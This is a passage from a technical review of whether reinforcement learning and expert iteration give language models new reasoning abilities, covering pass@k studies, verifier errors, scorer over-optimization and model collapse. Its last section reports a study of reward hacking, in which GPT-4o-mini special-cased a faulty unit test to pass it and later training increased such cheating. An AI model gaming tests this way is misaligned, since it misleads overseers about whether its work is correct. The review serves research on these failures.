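The best-known evidence against new abilities comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested open models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model many tries per problem. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The number of tries, k, went up to 128 on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems. They also ran smaller comparisons on programming and on questions about images.

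In all three areas, the trained model led with one try, but the base model overtook it as the number of tries, k, grew. In mathematics, the base model usually caught up when k was in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. On AIME, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead, but its base model eventually passed it.

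Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at intervals on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
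| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the useful gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Three of six training algorithms compared slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, so the loss isn't inevitable early in training.

The trained models solved few problems that their base models had missed. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

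Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning draws out reasoning the base model already has, and that the base model limits what this training can achieve. By contrast, a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model at every k they plotted. Their reinforcement learning results support "beyond the base model" in the first of the three senses, a higher success rate on a single try, but count against the second, solving problems that were out of practical reach.

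### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

A made-up example with only two problems is enough to produce the crossing. Before training, a model solves problem A in 10% of tries and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A in 60% and B in 0.1%.

| Tries | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 1% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 30% |
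| 16 | 81% | 100% | 15% | 1.6% | 48% | 51% |
| 32 | 97% | 100% | 27% | 3.2% | 62% | 52% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 23% | 96% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 19 tries. With one try, the average depends mostly on A, where the trained model is much better. By 32 tries, both models almost always solve A, so only B separates them. The last row shows that the trained model can still solve B, though a tenth as often per try, and with enough tries the curves meet again.

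Training could easily have this effect. With eight tries per problem, the model solves A at least once 57% of the time and B only 8% of the time. Most of the rewarded solutions therefore use the approach that works on A. If B needs a different approach, training can make the model less likely to try it.

An average can also hide new abilities. If training made a third problem solvable but made two others like B unsolvable, pass@256 would still fall. Wu and colleagues counted both kinds of change in *The Invisible Leash* and found that more questions lost a verified solution than gained one. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solved. Some of the apparent gains could be chance,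 since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each try fails all 256 tries about 60% of the time.

In a more direct test from the same paper, updating the model only on problems where all eight tries had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Those updates contained no correct solutions and only made the sampled wrong answers less likely. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On two other difficult benchmarks, the refined method only about matched the base model. It also lost some single-try accuracy. Still, the usual fall in pass@k seems to depend heavily on which problems the model trains on.

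### Ability or luck

Guessing is a serious concern when k is large. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A model's wrong answers aren't spread evenly over that range, so the 64% figure doesn't estimate how often models succeed by luck, but it shows that a correct final answer alone is weak evidence at that k.

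Yue and colleagues knew that a model can reach a correct answer by luck, so they read the reasoning by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed 12 questions that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning. Of the hardest remaining problems that the base model had answered correctly, it had a sound solution for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case. The trained model's figure was four out of six. The programming results also show the crossing, and passing a full set of unit tests by luck is much harder than guessing a final answer.

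It is not always clear, however, whether a correct answer reflects ability or luck. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct concerns 900 residents and four kinds of possession. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then treats 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. The sample shows that the base model could find the right method, but it isn't good evidence that the model could carry out the calculation.

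Luck probably doesn't explain the crossing. A rare correct solution is still of little use without a checker to find it, but a training loop has one and can use the solution as data for the next round.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, give a mathematical account of how a model could improve without learning anything new. They study a model that verifies its own answers. It can't create information it doesn't have, but it may have knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely brings out. In their account, sharpening shifts the model's probability towards the answers that score highest on some measure of its own confidence.

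In the version they analyse, the rating is log p(y|x), the log of the probability the model assigns to the whole answer y given the prompt x. Let y\* be the most probable answer. Calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding y\* can be extremely hard, because picking the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable answer. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y\* with probability at least 1 − δ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts.

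One way to get there closely resembles a round of expert iteration. The model samples N answers to each of n prompts, keeps the most probable answer to each prompt and trains on those. How well this works depends on the coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y\*|x)

If the most probable answer has a 1% chance on every prompt, C is 100. C is an average, so a few prompts where that answer has a tiny chance can dominate it. If the chance is one in a million on just 1% of prompts, C is at least 10,000.

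Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor in the number of samples, the guarantee says that the share of prompts on which sharpening fails is at most about

log|Π| / (δ·n) + C / N

where |Π| is the number of different models the training could produce. More prompts shrink the first term, and more samples per prompt shrink the second. With C at 100, getting the second term down to 5% takes about 2,000 samples per prompt. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound: in the worst case, any method that learns only by sampling from the base model and scoring the samples needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C.

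The guarantee concerns the most probable answer, which may be wrong. If a model's most probable answer to a trick question is the common mistake, sharpening will lead it to make that mistake almost every time. The theorem also assumes the network can represent the distribution of selected answers, which training may not achieve in practice. In the paper's experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often did better than picking the most probable token at each step, so probability and correctness tend to go together.

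The lower bound applies to learners that take all their samples from the original model, whereas a loop samples from a model that keeps changing. It therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can't go beyond its base model. Huang and colleagues also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on coverage if the set of possible models has a suitable structure. An outside verifier also supplies information that a self-rating model lacks. The theory explains how a model can become more reliable at what it can already do, but leaves open whether it can gain new abilities.

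### Tasks the base model never solves

The result depends on k, the number of tries allowed. In the example above, the result changes at 19 tries, and the difference disappears by 10,000. One reasonable choice of k is the number of tries at each problem during training. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem. That comes to about 230 tries at each of the 2,000 training problems, so their k of 256 was fair by that standard.

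The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that base models fail completely. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old online game where players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only tapes that contain a particular sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries at each.

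Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues next gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This helped at first, but progress soon levelled off with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising abruptly to nearly 100%, although no outside model had supplied any solutions.

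This supports the second sense of "beyond the base model". If the puzzles were about equally hard, 12,800 failures in a row would make a success rate above about 0.023% unlikely. Even at that rate, the base model would have solved only about 11% of the puzzles in the roughly 500 tries per puzzle that training used before the jump. With 10,000 tries each, it might have solved most of them. The result therefore shows that solutions were out of the base model's practical reach, but not that it was unable to produce them.

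On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution. Starting with easier puzzles worked as a substitute for partial credit only when those puzzles also involved matching patterns. Puzzles of similar difficulty that involved reading colours as numbers didn't help.

An earlier project, ProRL, ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Sun and colleagues, it extended what the model could solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They point out that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell what caused the gain. Long training can't be enough by itself, because in Yue and colleagues' run, more steps on the same 2,000 problems lowered pass@256.

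In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch, so they could see what it had learned. They taught it the rules of an artificial grammar, in which one string of letters can replace another, then rewarded it for reducing a long word to a given letter within 256 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest test groups in 1,024 tries each. Afterward, it solved such problems within 16 tries.

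The trained network had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. Most of these shortcuts appeared late, after the network had become better at applying single rules. The hard problems were hard because their step-by-step solutions didn't fit in 256 tokens, so part of the gain was learning to do in fewer tokens what the network could already do in more steps. But the shortcuts themselves were new, because the original network's training data contained only single-rule steps.

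The experiment also included a loop very close to expert iteration, which trained only on the successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving and ended far ahead on the hard problems. Both methods tried many shortcuts, but the loop kept far more invalid ones. Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and six failures. The loop trains the model on that whole success, including the invalid step. GRPO makes the step less likely, because it is more common in the failures. A checker that tested every step, as Lean does, would remove most of this disadvantage.

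Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 tries. After training, with 16 tries per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty. It also correctly applied a related shortcut, which training had never required, in seven of nine circuits.

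### Combining known skills

One explanation for these gains is that training makes individual steps more reliable, which brings longer problems within practical reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. With 20 steps and a 60% chance of getting each one right, a model completes the chain about once in 27,000 tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The problem has gone from practically out of reach to fairly easy, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it already knew. Greater reliability on short problems can therefore give a model the ability to solve long ones.

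The model also has to combine the steps, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning can teach this. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught a model individual functions that transform strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined them. The model learned to combine functions, even in problems more complex than those it had trained on, and applied the skill to a different task whose basic operations it already knew. Training on single functions alone didn't have this effect. Yuan and colleagues also argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for tasks where the base model already does well when given many tries.

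In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill at chained algebra problems to chains of three to five parts, but only after the model had seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, training produced no improvement, even though the model could do every part separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and their success rate on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero. Sun and colleagues got better results with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on single features such as gravity or a moving box, their model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two, up from almost none. It still failed on unusual cases that needed a different idea.

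Training on combined problems works more reliably. *Composition-RL* (2026) chains mathematics problems together so that the answer to one becomes an input to the next. After training on chains of two, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are average scores, so they support only the first sense. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

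Some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the Countdown number puzzle and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. What the model learned carried over to larger puzzles and to tree shapes it hadn't seen. The model learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained weak on some lopsided ones.

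*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a likely reason for the disagreement: training can build on a combination of operations only if the model sometimes produces it. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Some models also saw 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the operations. All the models then received the same reinforcement learning on combined problems. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning, and the later scores are averages of three runs.

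| Model | Mixed examples seen | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 300 | 96.0% → 98.9% | 98.7% → 99.8% |

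All the models could carry out each operation almost perfectly. Without mixed examples, neither Gemma nor Qwen solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 tries before reinforcement learning, yet Gemma then improved and Qwen didn't. The training logs record that Gemma had already solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries each. These few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough to get the training started. The test used separate problems and missed them, so a model that scores zero in a fixed number of tries may still improve with training.

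Qu concludes that whether training adds abilities depends on the model's starting point. If complete solutions are already fairly common, training mainly makes them more reliable. If the model has the parts but almost never combines them, a few examples or lucky successes can lead to large gains at every k. If it lacks the parts, it usually needs other training first. This explanation fits most of the conflicting results, although the experiment used small models and very simple operations. Testing the parts separately can mislead, because some models that failed every isolated test of the second operation still learned to use it in mixed problems.

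### Repeating the loop with new problems

Yue and colleagues contrast their results with those of AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving without an obvious limit. They suggest that a language model has too many possible outputs to explore from scratch, and that pretraining makes exploration possible but also keeps it close to familiar answers.

Their runs did repeat the loop, since reinforcement learning samples from the latest model at every step. But they used the same problems throughout and sampled only eight whole answers per problem. AlphaProof, which went far beyond its starting network, had tens of millions of problems, a tree search and a check on every proof step. So a limit measured in their runs may not apply to a system like AlphaProof.

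Falling pass@k still matters to a loop, because the simplest kind of expert is the apprentice sampled k times with a reliable checker to pick out the correct answers. If training raises the apprentice's pass@1 but lowers its pass@k, the next round will find solutions to fewer problems, even though the apprentice is better on a single try. The effect may be smaller in expert iteration than in reinforcement learning, judging by the best-of-32 scores in Gu and colleagues' work on shortening proofs.

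Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a loop that changes its problems as the model improves. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 tries per problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They picked 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to them, and then ran reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

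This is evidence for the second sense on ordinary mathematics, but we can't count all of the gain as self-improvement, because the stronger model supplied some of the solutions. It did so for only a few dozen problems, but Qu's results show that a small number of examples can change a lot, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model raises the whole pass@k curve.

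The dispute remained open in November 2026. In the same month as Qu's paper, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. That finding would fit a gain in reliability, but a model might also combine steps in new ways without changing how it represents mistakes in them. The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks and models with at most 4 billion parameters, while the strongest evidence against them comes from ordinary mathematics with a fixed set of problems. Repeating Cai and colleagues' three rounds without the stronger model's solutions would show how much of the 9.8 points the loop can produce by itself.

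## What limits the quality of the data

The model trains only on outputs that pass the filter. AlphaProof had a nearly perfect checker and about 80 million statements. Most loops have a weaker checker and far fewer problems, and more search doesn't always make up for that.

### Wrong verdicts

The formula in the first section assumed a verifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it accepts a share t of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, and that the model solves the problem with probability p. Then p·t of all attempts are correct and accepted, (1 − p)·f are wrong and accepted, and the share of accepted answers that are correct is

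p·t / [ p·t + (1 − p)·f ]

The table applies this to a verifier that accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones.

| Solve rate | Correct answers accepted in 10,000 tries | Wrong answers accepted in 10,000 tries | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 85% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row. It multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which here is 50. Even odds become 50 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 become only about 1 to 2. The worst data therefore come from the hardest problems, where a good example would teach the model most. At a 1% solve rate, the verifier could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers if 90% of the accepted answers were to be correct.

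The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, so drawing more doesn't make the accepted answers more accurate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends the calculation to a system that draws N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Its chance of being right is the share of accepted answers that are correct, multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that a single attempt passes. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the system's chance of being right approaches that share but can't exceed it.

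The error rate also depends on how many accepted answers the loop keeps per problem. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of problems with solve rates of 50% and 1%, and the model gets 64 tries at each problem. If the loop keeps every accepted answer, about 94% of the kept answers are correct, because most of them come from the easier problems. If it keeps one answer per problem, about 68% are correct.

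Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false positives in code. Their verifier was the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and they used much larger test suites to check which accepted programs worked. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For many of the weaker models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so those models couldn't have matched GPT-4o with any amount of resampling. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. One wrong program converted decimals to whole numbers and passed because the original tests used only whole numbers.

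The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of attempts allowed. Easy tasks are solved within a few tries, and a program that passes on one of the remaining hard tasks is more likely to be a false positive. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the four models Stroebl and colleagues examined did best with five attempts or fewer, even if computation was free. They suspect that a weak model with imperfect tests can't produce good enough data to train a competitive reasoning model, but they didn't test this by training one.

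Iyengar reports a result that seems to be the opposite: a larger share of stronger models' wrong programs pass the HumanEval tests. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Both results can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. To illustrate with made-up solve rates, if a model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept wrong programs at GPT-4o's rate, about 3% of its accepted programs would be wrong. For a model that is right 10% of the time, at Vicuna's rate, the figure would be about 12%. But on a problem that the strong model solves only 1% of the time, 97% of its accepted programs would be wrong if the 31% rate still applied. That rate is an average over tasks and could be quite different for a particular hard problem. Still, expert iteration may make a model's mistakes harder to catch as it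 improves the model.

The best remedy is a second check that makes different mistakes. If two independent checks each passed 2% of wrong answers, only 0.04% would pass both. At a 1% solve rate, this would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 34% to 96%. But real checks often share their mistakes. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged solutions to competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so its acceptance raised the odds that an answer was correct by a factor of only 1.8. A majority vote over nine such calls did no better, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised the average share of accepted answers that were correct from 56.9% to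 63.8%.

### Over-optimizing a learned scorer

Many tasks have no tests or known answers, so developers train a network to score outputs, then keep the output with the highest score. A larger search then has more chances to find an output that the network overrates.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are right and score 8, and 79.9% are wrong and score 5. The remaining one in a thousand is wrong but has some feature that the scorer overrates, so it scores 10. Best-of-n picks a right answer when the sample contains at least one right answer and no overrated one, which has a probability of

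0.999^n − 0.799^n

| Answers sampled | 1 | 4 | 24 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chosen answer is right | 20% | 59% | 97% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |

The average score of the chosen answer keeps rising throughout the table, so the scores alone would not reveal the problem, which researchers call over-optimization. The scorer is very accurate on typical answers, but best-of-n with a large n selects only from the answers it scores highest. Iyengar proves in general that as n grows, the accuracy of the chosen answer approaches that of the answers with the very highest scores. Gao and colleagues studied the same effect in 2022, as Stroebl and colleagues note, and found that optimizing against a learned reward model can lower true performance.

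Whether combining weak verifiers helps depends on the task. Iyengar tested a score that combines many of them, using it to choose among 4 to 64 answers. On competition mathematics, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking any answer that a judge accepted. On GPQA, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

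Developers can limit the damage by keeping n moderate and by comparing the scorer's choices with a few reliable labels in every round. They have to repeat the comparison because the model changes between rounds. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed score threshold more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. Unit tests have no threshold to reset, so developers who use them have to write better tests.

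### When the model judges its own answers

In some loops the scorer is the model itself. The hope is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured whether this is true with what they call the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps − accuracy of all the answers

If a model gets 40% of its answers right, and 46% of those it approves are right, the gap is 6 percentage points. One round of training should improve the model by at least this gap, minus any loss from imitating the approved answers imperfectly. The same two factors determine the rate of improvement in Hex, where tree search takes the place of the model's own judgement.

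Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models had a zero or negative gap under nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. Models with more pretraining closed a larger share of the distance to a perfect score. A stronger judge widened the gap, but a stronger answering model narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot.

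Some tasks offer almost nothing to gain. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but its gap was under one point. A model that doesn't know who won an election can't recognize the right name either. On small sudoku puzzles, the same model started at only 9% accuracy but had a gap of 17 points. Smaller Qwen models had almost no gap on sudoku, apparently because they couldn't check a completed grid, even though the check is simple in principle.

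When Song and colleagues ran the loop repeatedly, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Some of the first round's improvement came from the smaller models learning to put answers in the required format, not from better reasoning. Without new information, the model eventually has no mistakes left that it can recognize.

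Combining different ways of asking the model to judge can help. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the probability it gives to the word "Correct" produced a gap of 5.3 points, and asking it to explain itself and give a score out of ten produced a gap of 2.8 points. Keeping only the answers that passed both raised the gap to 7.7 points.

Judging is harder still when experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and experienced researchers scored them. The researchers at first agreed only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68% on the judgements they felt strongly confident about. The final test uses 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and the estimated human agreement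 on these pairs is 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including some that do very well on general tests of agents. There were so few pairs that each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web.

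Fable 5's 60% accuracy on the 92 pairs is a poor basis for training data, since two in five of the resulting preferences would be wrong. Its accuracy may be even lower in a loop that uses best-of-n, which always compares answers to the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, as they seem to be, it chose correctly on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly they answer it.

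### Lost variety

Training a model on its own output can make its later output less varied, even if all the training data is correct, because a finite sample always leaves out some of what the model could have produced. Over many rounds of this training, rare kinds of output disappear and quality can decline too, which researchers call model collapse.

A toy calculation shows how fast this can happen. Imagine a model that perfectly reproduces the mix of answers in its training set. It writes N = 100 answers, the next copy trains on only those, and so on. A type of answer that makes up 1% of the mix has a 37% chance of being absent from the next set, and then it is gone for good. Let D be the chance that two randomly chosen answers are of different types. On average, each round multiplies D by

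1 − 1/N

After 100 rounds, about 37% of the original variety remains.

Now suppose the developers keep all the old data and add each round's 100 answers to it. In round k, the new answers make up only one part in k + 1 of the collection, so the accidents of sampling matter less and less. The multiplier becomes

1 − 1/[ N·(k + 1)² ]

In this case the losses add up to less than 1% however long the loop runs. Real models also make errors that this calculation leaves out, but it explains why keeping old data helps so much. Mixing in human examples, as AlphaProof did, should also help, because it restores rare types that the model has stopped producing.

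Filtering stops wrong answers from building up, and Song and colleagues call a reliable verifier one of the most effective ways to prevent collapse. But the accepted answers can still become more alike, since an ordinary filter doesn't check whether a solution differs from the others. This is one reason pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises.

Data quality also depends on how varied the model's behavior is at the start. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, ran expert iteration on a simulated robot that unloads four boxes from a truck. The robot first learned to imitate a planning program that could choose among several boxes and several ways to grip each one. Normally, researchers record the planner's complete runs, which show only one choice in each situation. For a second training set of the same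 size, Chew Chia and colleagues paused the planner at about a tenth of the time steps and had it generate ten separate plans from the same position.

A robot policy trained on the second set kept more of the planner's variety. In one situation with four possible grips, ten samples from this policy included three of the grips, while ten samples from the ordinary policy all used the same one. Chew Chia and colleagues then started expert iteration from both policies, and from the ordinary policy with random noise added as it ran. In each round, the search drew 10 candidate actions and used the simulator to pick the best.

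The policy with the planner's variety, which gave it several good ways of doing the task, improved most in how often and how quickly it emptied the truck, although its success rate slipped a little in later rounds. The ordinary policy succeeded more often over the rounds but hardly got faster, because its candidates were too similar for the search to find a better one. Adding noise helped the search at first, but the policy then learned the imprecise movements the noise produced. Its motions became jerky, and its success rate and speed both fell in later rounds.

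More search didn't make up for the ordinary policy's lack of variety. The ordinary policy did better with 100 candidates than with 10, but still much worse than the varied policy with 10. Collecting data for the varied policy took about 30 times as much computation, because the planner had to generate many extra plans. In a simpler test, Chew Chia and colleagues found that the varied policy's advantage disappeared when both methods had 100 times as much data. Large language models may already have enough data to capture this kind of variety, so the result might not carry over to them.

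### Running out of useful problems

As the first section explained, the model learns little from problems it always or never solves, and a fixed set can contain many that it never solves. Iyengar found that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had an average success rate of 27% on 128 competition problems. If the problems had all been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries each. It solved only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the problems.

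Using a second model to search doesn't help much when both fail on the same problems. Splitting the tries between Llama and Gemma, a Google model, raised the share of problems solved by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if their failures had been independent. On another benchmark, 26 of the 500 software issues had not been solved by any of the 175 agent systems submitted.

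Problems the model cannot solve can add wrong answers to the training data as well as waste computation. If a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, it has a 73% chance of accepting at least one in 64 failed attempts at such a problem. A loop that increases the search budget after each failure, as AlphaProof's matchmaker does, therefore needs a very reliable verifier.

With a fixed set of problems, developers can move computation to where it is useful, but further gains require new problems. Iyengar tested a rule that stops work on a programming problem as soon as one answer passes and uses the remaining computation on unsolved problems. With this rule, the models solved 0.56 percentage points more problems than with a fixed plan that used the same amount of computation. The gain was modest because none of the models could solve most of the remaining problems.

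One source is the model itself. In Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, a single language model both writes programming tasks and solves them. The tasks come in three types. The solver may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs the code, so the solver doesn't need a human answer key. If r is the average success rate of several attempts at a new task, the model's reward for writing the task is

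1 − r, or zero if every attempt fails

A task therefore gets no reward if the solver always gets it right or if it is impossible. With eight attempts, the highest reward is 0.875, for a task that the solver gets right once. This favours harder tasks than the p(1 − p) rule from the first section does. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way gained about 15 points on average across several mathematics tests, although its training included no mathematics problems and no tasks written by people.

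Like self-play in Go, this method keeps supplying problems of about the right difficulty, but the model may never generate the kinds that would reveal its weaknesses. A task can also be difficult for uninteresting reasons, such as needlessly tangled code, and the reward doesn't separate this from difficulty worth mastering. The method depends on Python to give the right answer. Without such a checker, a model that wrote both the questions and the answers would have to judge its own answers.

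### Traits that a filter doesn't check

A filter checks only certain properties of an output, but the model trains on the whole output. Uesato and colleagues showed that a correct final answer can come with faulty reasoning. Later experiments found that habits can pass through a filter even when it makes no mistakes about the properties it checks.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems with a few tests, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass the wrong test was to cheat by writing a special case for it. They added an instruction to pass the tests even if that meant cheating, and the model then cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, which they checked by hand and with a language model. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples with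 the instruction removed. The trained model cheated more than the original on new problems of the same kind.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest answers. Half of it mentioned the tests, and about a third included an intention to pass them. In one example, the model's reasoning identifies a test that gives the wrong minimum of three numbers and discusses a workaround, but the model then writes the correct function. Training on many such examples makes the model more likely to reason about cheating without being told to, and sometimes it then cheats. When Azarbal and colleagues kept the instruction during training, cheating fell.

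The effect depends on how the model behaved beforehand. The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot. Training GPT-4.1 with the instruction left in reduced cheating more. The experiment used a small dataset and one kind of task, and it did not test the data with the reasoning removed, which would have shown directly whether the reasoning caused the increase. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat.

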